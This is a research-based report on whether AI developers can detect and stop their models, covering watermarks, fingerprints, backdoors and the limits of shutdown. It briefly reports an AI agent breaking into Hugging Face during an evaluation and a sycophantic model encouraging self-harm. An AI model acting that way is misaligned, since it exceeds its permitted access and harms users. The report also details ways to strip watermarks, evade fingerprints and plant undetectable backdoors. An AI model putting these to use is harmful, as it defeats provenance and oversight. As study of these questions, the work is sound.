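# Does building an AI system give its developers a lasting edge in detecting and stopping it?

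## What developers know about their models that outsiders do not

The developer of an AI model is the organisation that designs and trains it. Few organisations can afford to do this for the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. These companies keep much of what they know private. It seems reasonable to suppose that a model's developer also knows best how to recognise it, notice when it goes wrong and shut it down. Makers of other goods are often in that position. A carmaker, for example, can trace a part by its serial number, hear about faults from its dealers and recall the cars.

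The assumption that developers have an edge in detecting and stopping their own AI systems needs checking. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model behind the attack. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI said five days later that the models were its own. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs before the break-in.

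### Weights, and the ways people change them

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large file of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's help.

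Altering a model is far cheaper than making one. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new data, such as radiology images, which changes its weights and so its behaviour. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. Quantization stores each weight with less numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each produces a derivative model, one made from another model's weights.

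Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. Someone puts questions to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and that the method can also spread the abilities of closed models.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, either an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. Anthropic's Claude 4 is closed, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. Some companies offer partial access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its weights. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data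 and training code private, so they still have information that outsiders lack.

### Five holdings

A developer has five things that outsiders usually lack: the weights, the training record, secret keys, usage logs and control of the servers.

Developers can use the weights to observe the numbers passing through the network while it runs. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began analysing the internals of its models to study their situational awareness, which is roughly whether a model registers its circumstances, such as being in a test. Users of a closed model can only send inputs and read outputs.

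The training record lists which data went into the model and in what order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses that order to test whether one model derives from another. The test relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text and retain late examples better than early ones. Suppose Alice trained a model and suspects that Bob's chatbot runs on a derivative of it. She measures the probability that Bob's model assigns to each of a set of passages from her training data, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passages' position in her training run. If Bob's model is unrelated to hers, the correlation should be close to zero, because her training order was shuffled at random. Somebody with the same access to Bob's chatbot but without the training record could not run the test.

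A secret key is the information needed to check a mark that a developer has planted in a model. For instance, the developer might train the model to give a fixed reply to an odd phrase, keep the phrase secret, and later try it on a suspect model.

Usage logs record what people asked a model and what it did. They can help a developer notice a trick that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. For example, a user might ask in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch to start the engine. Either question alone could come from a hobbyist. A company whose logs tie both conversations to one account can see them together, though Bengio and colleagues warn that this kind of misuse remains hard to detect.

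A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. External evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. Only OpenAI could withdraw it, and the company went back to the previous version. That August it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. Users were soon downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release.

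Developers also know things such as which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They may also have stronger models in-house than anything the public can use. They know how they trained a model, but how it arrives at a particular answer is largely opaque to them, because what it has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers. The techniques for interpreting those numbers rely on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup".

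### What "detect" and "stop" can mean

People use "detect" for at least four different jobs, and an advantage in one may be worth nothing in another.

A text watermark can help show whether a model wrote a text, such as a student's essay. It is a slight statistical bias in word choice that someone with the key can measure. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text watermarks from fingerprints, which are used to show that one model derives from another. A developer needs a fingerprint when an employee or a hacker has leaked its model's weights, or when somebody has republished its open model in breach of the licence. The developer may have planted the fingerprint, or it may be a natural feature of the model.

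The case that developers have an edge is weakest for recognizing their own models by general behavior. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative, so general resemblance is poor evidence that one model was derived from another.

A fingerprint can show which model is running, but not whether it is deceiving its user or helping with a crime. To look for such misbehaviour, a company that hosts the model can inspect what users type, what the model returns, the network's internal activity, and the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

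Checking for a watermark requires a text, and checking for a fingerprint requires a suspect model, so a developer with neither needs another way to discover that a copy is running. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the risks of open release that the developer can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Even publicly shared models are hard to search. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods, while users may upload thousands of new models a day. Such a search would not find a copy on a private machine.

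"Stop" also has several meanings. In the mildest sense, the model refuses certain requests because it was trained to. Copies of the weights keep this disposition, but anyone who holds them can try to train it away. In another sense, the developer cuts off the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of a developer that hosts its own model, which include limiting how fast a customer can send requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The strongest sense is removing every copy, and there is no reliable way to do that. Hugging Face and similar platforms can take a model down, which makes it harder for casual users to get but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. So when a company announces that it has shut down a model, it has cut off a service,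 but copies may survive elsewhere.

### When the secret gets out

Cryptographers faced a version of this problem long before AI. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because a method used by thousands of people will eventually leak. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The Encyclopedia of Cryptography, Security and Privacy's entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023) contrasts both with "security through obscurity", the hope that nobody will find out how the system works.

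Some of a developer's advantages last only as long as a secret is kept, while others survive disclosure. Suppose Alice trains her model to give a set reply to a secret phrase. Once Bob learns the phrase, he can block it or train the reply out of his copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe an earlier method with the same weakness, which compares how well Bob's model does on Alice's training text and on similar text that she held back. If the held-back text gets out, Bob can train on it too and erase the difference. The test that Kuditipudi and colleagues propose does not rely on keeping details of the training private, a property they call transparency, so Alice's statistical argument holds even if she publishes her data, its order and the method.

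If a model's trigger phrase leaks after other people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot plant a new phrase in those copies. Ordinary ciphers mostly avoid this problem because the owner of a leaked key can switch to a new one.

Once Alice publishes her training order, everyone else can run the test too, so she keeps the ability but loses her edge over outsiders. This has already happened in a small way. Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford ran their test on Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models that other organisations had trained and documented in public. Any advantage therefore raises two separate questions, whether it still works after disclosure and whether only the developer still has it.

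A developer's control of its servers does not depend on secrecy. OpenAI could publish exactly how it switches a model off and would still be the only party able to do so on its own machines. That advantage ends when a working copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The test that Alice runs on Bob's model comes with a proof that covers every case meeting its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. She computes the correlation for her real training order, then for *m* random reorderings of the same data, and looks at where the real order ranks. If she shuffled her data and Bob's model is independent of her training run, the real order is equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 ranks. With 99 reorderings, it ranks first one time in a hundred when Bob is innocent. Alice therefore knows her false positive rate in advance, whatever her data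 contained and whatever model Bob uses. (In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues skip most of the reshuffling and use the known distribution of the correlation under independence, which lets them reach far smaller error rates.) If she did not shuffle, the guarantee does not hold. The proof also does not establish how often she would catch a guilty Bob.

That requires experiments. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would show a correlation as strong as the one they found no more than about once in 100 million trials. This is strong evidence about models with 1 to 12 billion weights and the modifications in the sample, but applying it to much larger models, or to a Bob who tries hard to avoid detection, is extrapolation. Experiments on misbehaviour are similarly limited, because a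 laboratory test may miss what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues describe language models that, after fine-tuning to sound warm, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

Records of real events show how actual attackers and companies behaved under pressure, in conditions that no experimenter chose. They are also the most selective kind of evidence, because they include only what somebody noticed and then chose or was required to publish. The account often comes from the company whose conduct is at issue. Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safeguards work. A developer's count of the abuses it caught cannot by itself give a detection rate, because the abuses it missed go unrecorded unless somebody else finds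 them.

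## What mathematical proofs say about secret marks

A developer who plants a secret mark in a model's text or weights hopes for an advantage that outsiders can neither copy nor destroy. Some cryptographic theorems show that only the holder of the key can find a certain mark, while others show that anyone can remove it. Both can be true because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker has, so the developer's advantage depends largely on which assumptions hold in practice.

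### The green list

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives a raw score to every token in its vocabulary, which often contains 50,000 or more. A formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw the next token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a mark in these random choices.

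Suppose Alice runs the model. Before each token is drawn, her software combines the previous token with her secret key and feeds the result to a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list is a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, say half. The software adds a bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual. The split changes with the previous token, so no token is green throughout the text.

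The bonus has a large effect only where the model has more than one likely next word. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of green tokens by about 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one was green, the green one now comes up 88% of the time. But if "Obama" had a probability of 99.9% after "Barack" and happens to be red, it still comes up at least 99.3% of the time. This protects the quality of the text, but it also leaves little trace of the mark in computer code, stock phrases and memorised passages.

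To test a text, Alice rebuilds the lists with her key and counts the green tokens. If somebody wrote the text without knowing the lists, about γT of its T tokens should be green. With g green tokens, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The z-score is the surplus of green tokens, measured in standard deviations. Flagging texts with a z-score above 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

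When γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If Alice counts 140, z is 40 / 7.07 = 5.66. An unmarked text would score that high by chance about 8 times in a billion.

Now Bob replaces half the tokens with unmarked ones. About 70 of the 100 tokens he keeps are green, as are about 50 of the 100 new ones, so the green count drops to 120 and z drops to 2.83, below Alice's threshold. She could lower the threshold to 2.83, but then she would wrongly flag about 23 of every 10,000 unmarked texts. She could also ask for more text. The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of T, so she would need four times as much text, 800 tokens with 480 green, to bring z back to 5.66.

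This calculation favours Alice because it assumes that Bob replaces one continuous stretch. Each token's green list depends on the token before it, so a surviving token that follows a new one is green only by chance. If Bob replaces a random half of the tokens, only about a quarter of the positions keep both their original token and the one before it. The count then falls to about 110 and z to 1.41, and Alice needs sixteen times as much text.

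The test requires the text and the key but not the weights or the servers. Alice's edge therefore comes entirely from having the key, which she can share with a school or a regulator, and which someone could steal.

### Marks that outsiders cannot see

The green list distorts the model's probabilities, and outsiders can look for the distortion without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes one such test by Gloaguen and colleagues. The auditor repeatedly makes the model choose between the same few tokens while varying the words just before the choice and the text before those words. If the model uses a green list, some of the words just before the choice suppress a token regardless of the earlier text, and others never do. The test works only when the model's choice is uncertain, and it can mistake a model's ordinary habits for a watermark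 if they produce the same pattern.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, construct a watermark with no distortion for an outsider to find. They prove three things about it:

- **Undetectability:** without the key, no efficient program can tell the marked model from the original, even if it can choose its prompts in light of earlier answers.
- **Soundness:** a text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector.
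- **Completeness:** the detector catches a marked response, except with negligible probability, provided that enough randomness went into writing it.

Alice's method leaves the probabilities alone and changes the source of the random numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model writes in 0s and 1s and that the next digit should be a 1 with probability p. Ordinary software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. Alice's software follows the same rule but computes u from her key. The function it uses gives results that look random to anyone without the key, so a 1 is still as likely as before.

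Alice can later recompute each u and score the text without the prompt or the model's probabilities. She gives a digit a score of ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) if it is a 0. The average score per digit is 1 in a text unrelated to her key and 1 + ln 2 × H in a marked text, where H is the entropy of the choice, its unpredictability in bits. A fifty-fifty choice has an entropy of 1 and scores 1.69 on average, while a choice with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0 and averages 1, the same as unrelated text.

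If the developer reused the same random numbers for every response, users could notice the repetition. So the software writes the opening of each response with new random numbers. Once the opening is unpredictable enough, the software uses it and the key to generate the random numbers for the rest. The detector tries each possible opening of the response in turn.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Christ and colleagues also show that any such proof must assume some limit on the attacker's computing power. Without that limit, the attacker could collect enough samples and try every possible key to see whether one fits.

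Bob can remove an undetectable mark if the service lets him specify how a response begins. He requests a response and keeps only the first token, then requests another that starts with that token, keeps the next one, and so on. Because the mark is undetectable, each token he collects has practically the same distribution as one from the unmarked model, and so does the finished text. Christ and colleagues calculated that an 8,000-token text would cost $960 this way at GPT-4's 2023 prices, instead of $0.48. A much cheaper method, which also works against the green list, is to ask for an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis. This breaks up the sequences that the detector relies on.

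### Watermarks in the sand

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove a far more general result. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They show that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark can exist, even if the attacker knows neither the key nor which scheme the developer uses.

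The attacker needs a way to judge whether an output is a good answer to the prompt, and a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality up. He starts with the marked text, changes a few words, and keeps the change if the text is no worse. He repeats this many times, moving at random from one good answer to another.

Bob succeeds because the watermark has a low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags text written without the watermark can flag only a small share of all good answers. After enough steps, Bob's text is practically independent of his starting text and of the key, so the chance that the detector flags it is no higher than the false positive rate.

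In a test on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues used a small open model to propose the changes. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme. For two other schemes, it fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the changes and rated the originals better by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The assumption that Bob can judge quality seems to hold for everyday prose, because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, and Bob can use the marked model itself to grade answers. The assumption is less likely to hold for work at the limit of what the best models can do, if Bob relies on a weaker model that misses subtle damage.

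The assumption about small changes is harder to assess. It fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but then the answer can't carry a watermark either. Otherwise, it holds only if Bob can reach most of the good answers in a feasible number of small changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that he can in practice, but don't prove it for real language. Their experiments make it plausible for short news articles.

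The theorem also guarantees only that the text keeps its quality when the watermark is removed, not that it keeps its meaning. That is enough for a student who needs an essay that would earn the same grade and doesn't mind if it makes different points. It is less useful to someone who has to disguise a particular document and keep its content. A weak watermark, one that survives copying and light editing, is still useful for keeping a model's output out of training data or catching people who don't try to hide their use of the model.

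### What a public detector gives away

If Alice puts the detector online, Bob can stop changing his text as soon as it passes. He can't tell when he has made enough changes if she keeps the detector to herself, so he has to go on until he feels safe.

A public detector can also help Bob work out the green lists. When the previous h tokens determine each list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that mapping every list by brute force takes as many tokens as the vocabulary size to the power 1 + h. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens if h is 1, which they consider conceivable, and 125 trillion if h is 2. But a larger h makes the basic scheme more fragile, because each word Bob replaces changes more of the lists after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the detector watch for users who submit many slight variants of one text.

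Publishing the key is riskier still. With either of the keyed schemes above, anyone who can check the mark can also produce it, so Bob could write something libellous and make it look like the work of Alice's model. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, address this by embedding a digital signature in the text. Alice signs with a private key and publishes a second key that lets anyone check the signature but not produce it. But Bob can still run the detector on successive drafts until it finds no mark in one.

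### Marks in open weights

The watermarks above are all in the software that draws the tokens. Anyone who downloads the weights can replace that software with an ordinary version, which removes the mark without reducing the quality of the text. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the mark in the weights.

The last layer of a language model contains a number for each token, called a bias, that raises or lowers the token's score in every context. Alice adds a small random amount to each bias before release and keeps a list of the amounts as her key. If she has a suspect model's weights, she subtracts her original biases from the suspect's and checks whether the differences correlate with her list. If she has only text, she adds up the amounts for the distinct tokens in it. A marked model uses tokens with positive amounts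 more often, so the sum tends to be high.

To remove the mark, Bob has to undo Alice's changes without knowing their direction. With a vocabulary of n tokens, there are n directions to move in, and a random change mostly misses the right one. The proof shows that his change must therefore be nearly √n times as large as Alice's to cancel them. A change that large ruins the model, on the paper's measure of quality.

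The proof is narrower than the title suggests. For detection from text, it covers attackers who change only the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that other changes wouldn't help much more, but leave the proof to future work. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. With one of the smaller settings they discuss, it is useful only for texts with at least 125 distinct tokens, while most responses in their experiments had fewer than 100. The detector did better in the experiments than the proof guarantees. With larger changes to the biases, it caught at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens, not counting those with very few distinct tokens. The models tested were small, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights.

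The theorem's main premise is that Bob has limited knowledge of what good text looks like. Christ and colleagues say this assumption is unavoidable, because someone who can train a good model of his own can ignore Alice's. But Bob doesn't have to train anything if another developer has already published an unmarked model that is as good, and Alice can't make her competitors add marks. For an open-weight model, the premise is therefore reasonable only while the model is clearly better than the downloadable unmarked ones.

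Watermarks on closed models depend on a similar lead. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that an attacker with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked one. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters to a student, since a slightly older model can write a good essay. It matters more to someone who needs what only the newest models can do, because the watermark is an obstacle for them until open models catch up.

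### Backdoors that only their maker can find

A hidden feature of a model's weights can let whoever planted it control the model as well as recognise it. A backdoor is a mechanism that makes a model misbehave on inputs prepared with a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

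Mathematical proofs show that such backdoors can be infeasible to find in two settings. In one, the bank can only query the model, and the company hides a check for a digital signature in it. A few digits of the application carry the signature, and only the company can produce a valid one. Even someone who can query both the clean and the altered model could not feasibly find an input on which they differ. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because the company can build it to survive.

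If the bank has the weights and the training data, a backdoor is harder to hide, and the proofs that it can be done cover only certain simple networks. In these proofs, the company uses the right data and the right training method but tampers with the random numbers that go into it. To tell these numbers from untampered ones, the bank would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

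However, a hidden backdoor doesn't necessarily give its owner an advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider could manipulate the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner. Their own construction fixes this for a class of deep networks. The owner has a secret list of numbers that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. Nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

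Alice could prove she owns the model by revealing the list, which anyone can check by querying the model twice, once with zeros and once with the list. But the construction requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and ordinary chatbots train their first layer. This layer must also compress its input heavily. If it reduces n numbers to m, the statistical difference between a marked and an unmarked model is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, so even a hundredfold compression leaves a difference of around 0.1.

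Training a model to respond to a secret trigger is a simpler way to plant a mark. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this can't give cryptographic secrecy if the secret enters training only through the labels, which mark which examples count as triggers. If a training procedure can teach the model to recognise the triggers, Bob can run the same procedure and learn to recognise them too. He needs inside access and as many labelled examples as Alice used. The theorem doesn't give him a way to get those examples, so in practice a trigger may stay secret for as long as Alice never uses it.

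Bob may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, Bob picks a random number r and has the program compute x + r and y − r, then add the two results. Each of the three steps involves a random-looking sum, so all three are correct about 61% of the time. He repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because Bob almost never asks for that sum directly.

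The same idea provably works on prediction models if the correct answers roughly follow a simple enough rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. It only requires querying the model, so a customer could do it without the developer's help or knowledge. But writing an essay doesn't break down into random pieces the way addition does. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real systems, and the proofs don't yet establish whether Bob could clean a chatbot this way.

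### How well the assumptions are holding up

The proofs that favour the developer rest on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The undetectable watermark needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues needs certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to be hard. The newest encryption standards rely on the same kind of lattice problem, so a method for solving it would threaten them too. The removal attacks of Zhang and colleagues and of the 2024 paper on backdoors don't depend on any such problem being hard, so advances in code-breaking can weaken the developer's position but not the attacker's.

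A more immediate worry is that the proofs describe what happens as keys and texts get longer, while chatbots write short texts. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026) examines a newer family of undetectable watermarks designed to survive editing. These use pseudorandom codes, which look like random digits to outsiders but can be decoded by the key holder even after someone has changed a fixed share of the digits. The paper describes an earlier attack on watermarks for the language model DeepSeek and the image generator Stable Diffusion that took about 2²² (4 million) operations, a trivial amount of computing. Cryptographers usually want attacks to require about 2¹²⁸ operations. Reaching that level against the same attack would take far longer outputs than current language models produce. A typical response has a few hundred to a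 few thousand tokens.

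## Laboratory tests of model fingerprints

Most fingerprints are supported by experiments rather than proofs. Researchers mark a model, alter it and check whether the mark is still there. The results depend heavily on what the researchers assume about Bob. Many fingerprints survive if he only wants to adapt Alice's model for his own use, but far fewer survive if he suspects a fingerprint and tries to hide it.

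### Secret questions and answers

If Alice can only send questions to Bob's chatbot, then to check whether it runs her model she needs questions that her model answers in a particular way and unrelated models don't. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get them.

Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the developer fine-tunes the model on requests to decrypt a scrambled message, with a hint that the message is a fingerprint. The model learns to reply "Based on my fingerprint, the decryption is", followed by a secret word. The developer also trains it to apologise when the message is a random string, so that it doesn't give the secret reply to everyone who sends a similar request.

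The other way is to look for oddities in the finished model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tell the model to output a random word and add a string of tokens to the instruction. A search algorithm adjusts the string until the model gives two preselected words nearly equal probability, with one slightly ahead. Which word is ahead depends on fine details of the weights, so there is little reason to expect the same result from an unrelated model. Alice sends 300 of these prompts to Bob's chatbot and counts how often it favors the same word as her model. She then compares that count with the counts for models she knows are unrelated. For a model with 8 billion weights, finding the prompts takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor. The check takes 14 seconds if Bob's service reveals its probabilities, and 28 minutes if Alice has to send each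 prompt 100 times and count the answers.

Searching works on a model that is already public and leaves its weights unchanged. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Prompt2Fingerprint* that an outsider could also find such pairs in Alice's model and then claim the model as his own. A pair found this way can show that two models are related, but not who made the first one.

Alice also has to decide what counts as a match. She can require the reply to begin with the secret answer, accept the answer anywhere in the reply, or look only for a keyword. A looser rule catches more altered copies but also makes her more likely to accuse someone innocent.

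### After ordinary changes

In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether three kinds of planted fingerprint survived common modifications to the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Before the modifications, the model gave the secret answer to every secret question. The table shows the share of secret questions it still answered that way afterwards.

| Planted scheme | Fine-tuning on 300 examples | Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | Merging with a mathematics model |
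|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| UTF (uses barely trained tokens as triggers) | 75% | 3% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash (pairs each question with its own random word) | 0% | 0% | over 50% |

Zhang and colleagues think the first two schemes resist fine-tuning better because they link many triggers to the same reply, which spreads the association widely through the model. Chain & Hash ties each answer to a single question, so new training quickly overwrites the link. However, it was the only one of the three to survive merging, in mixtures close to half and half. Alice doesn't know in advance what Bob will do, so she might plant more than one kind of fingerprint, although each one she adds risks making the model worse.

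Quantization seems to do less harm. Prompt2Fingerprint, a 2026 scheme, puts a different mark in each customer's copy of a model so that developers can trace a leaked copy to the customer. Chen and colleagues train a second network to turn a written description of a mark into changes to the model's weights, which avoids fine-tuning the model again for each mark. Training takes 25 to 120 hours on one graphics card, and each new mark then takes a single pass through the network. They tested 300 marks on each of 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. After they quantized the models by cutting the precision of the weights from 32 bits to 8, between 94% and 100% of the marks still worked, about as many as before. They also fine-tuned 10 marked copies of each model, and 146 of the 150 kept their marks.

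Chen and colleagues used a lenient standard, however. A mark passed if the model's replies resembled the secret answer significantly more with the trigger than without it, across 100 attempts of each kind. Passing therefore shows that the trigger has an effect, but a checker who asks once may not see the exact answer. They didn't test merging or deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

The most realistic evidence on ordinary changes comes from Hu and colleagues, because people outside the study had made the altered models. They downloaded 463 further-trained and 230 quantized variants of five base models from Hugging Face. Using only the text of the replies, their method recognised 87% to 96% of the further-trained variants, depending on the base model, and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. The variants it missed had mostly lost a lot of ability. Missed variants of Mistral 7B, for example,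 scored about 20% lower than the original on general tests. The method wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models, but these were all variants of the other base models. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method separates close relatives, such as two models that one company trained separately on the same data.

### When the host tries to hide the model

In Nasery and colleagues' threat model, Bob has the weights of Alice's model and uses them to offer a chatbot to the public. He knows which fingerprinting scheme she used and could run it himself, but he doesn't know her secret pairs. He can alter the weights and interfere with the model's inputs and outputs. He has no other model that is equally good, because otherwise he wouldn't need hers.

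Bob succeeds if the secret questions stop working and his customers still get good answers. The evasion rate is the share of secret questions that no longer identify the model. The researchers measured answer quality on four benchmarks, which test instruction following, mathematics, advanced science and trivia. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion weights and gave them 16 or 128 fingerprints.

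| Scheme | What Alice relies on | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | A planted reply to a "decrypt this" request | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | An unusual question with a random word as the answer | 100% |
| Perinucleus | A natural question with a sensible but unlikely answer | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | A natural question with a longer, related answer | 100% |
| FPEdit | A short phrase and reply, written directly into selected weights | 100% |
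| EditMF | Invented facts about the heroes of novels that don't exist | 94% |
| MergePrint | An optimised nonsense question, planted so as to survive merging | 100% |
| RoFL | A nonsense question and answer found in the finished model | 100% |
| ProFLingo | A nonsense prefix that makes the model get an easy question wrong | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | A green-list bias trained into answers on one subject, such as health | 65% |

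The schemes share a few weaknesses. A model that has memorised a secret answer gives it with much more confidence than an ordinary answer, so Bob's software can spot and suppress it. Questions found by automatic search are often jumbles of word fragments in several alphabets, and Bob can refuse to answer them. The watermark leaks into answers on other subjects, where Bob can study it.

Bob's customers would hardly notice most of these defences. Refusing the nonsense questions barely affected the model's benchmark performance. Suppressing memorised answers usually lowered it by about 5%, and by up to 10% for a few schemes. Weakening the watermark lowered it by 8%.

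Alice can't easily make the secret answers less conspicuous, because pairs that the model has learned less firmly fade sooner when somebody fine-tunes it, but she can use a looser matching rule. When Nasery and colleagues accepted an FPEdit answer anywhere in the reply, evasion fell to about 90%, with a loss of around 10% of performance. For EditMF, they asked each question in four wordings and accepted one correct answer as enough. Evasion then fell to about 70% on a Llama model but stayed near 95% on a Qwen model.

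These rates are per question rather than per model, which matters for the two schemes that scored below 100%. Suppose Alice has planted 16 invented facts and Bob has a 94% chance of suppressing each one. If the failures are independent, he suppresses all 16 only 37% of the time (0.94¹⁶), so Alice usually gets at least one right answer. With 128 facts, he would almost never suppress them all. Whether one right answer is enough to accuse him depends on how often an unrelated model would guess an invented hero's name, which presumably happens very rarely.

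The watermark fared even better. After the attack, 35% of answers still passed a test that an unmarked model passes 1% of the time. If Alice asks 20 questions, she can expect about 7 passes from Bob's chatbot and 0.2 from an innocent one. Nasery and colleagues also say that repeated questions help, but warn that Bob might work out which subject she is asking about and block it. Asking more questions doesn't help with the eight schemes that had an evasion rate of 100%.

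If Bob can erase the fingerprint from the weights, he can stop filtering. MEraser does this by training the model further on 900 examples, and Bob doesn't need to know the secret pairs. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the three schemes from their comparison, in three models with 7 billion weights each. In all nine combinations, the share of secret questions that produced the secret answer fell from 100% to 0%.

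Zhang and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For Instructional Fingerprinting, it rose noticeably, from 4.8 to 7.3 in Llama 2 and from 4.3 to 9.1 in AmberChat. For the other two schemes, perplexity fell below its level in the fingerprinted models, probably because planting the fingerprint had made them worse. Scores on other language tests changed little. Zhang and colleagues also packaged the change as a small add-on, trained once and then merged into several marked models. This removed most of the fingerprints completely, though 37.5% of the UTF pairs survived in one case. But making the add-on requires an unmarked copy of the base model, which Bob won't have if Alice has released only marked ones.

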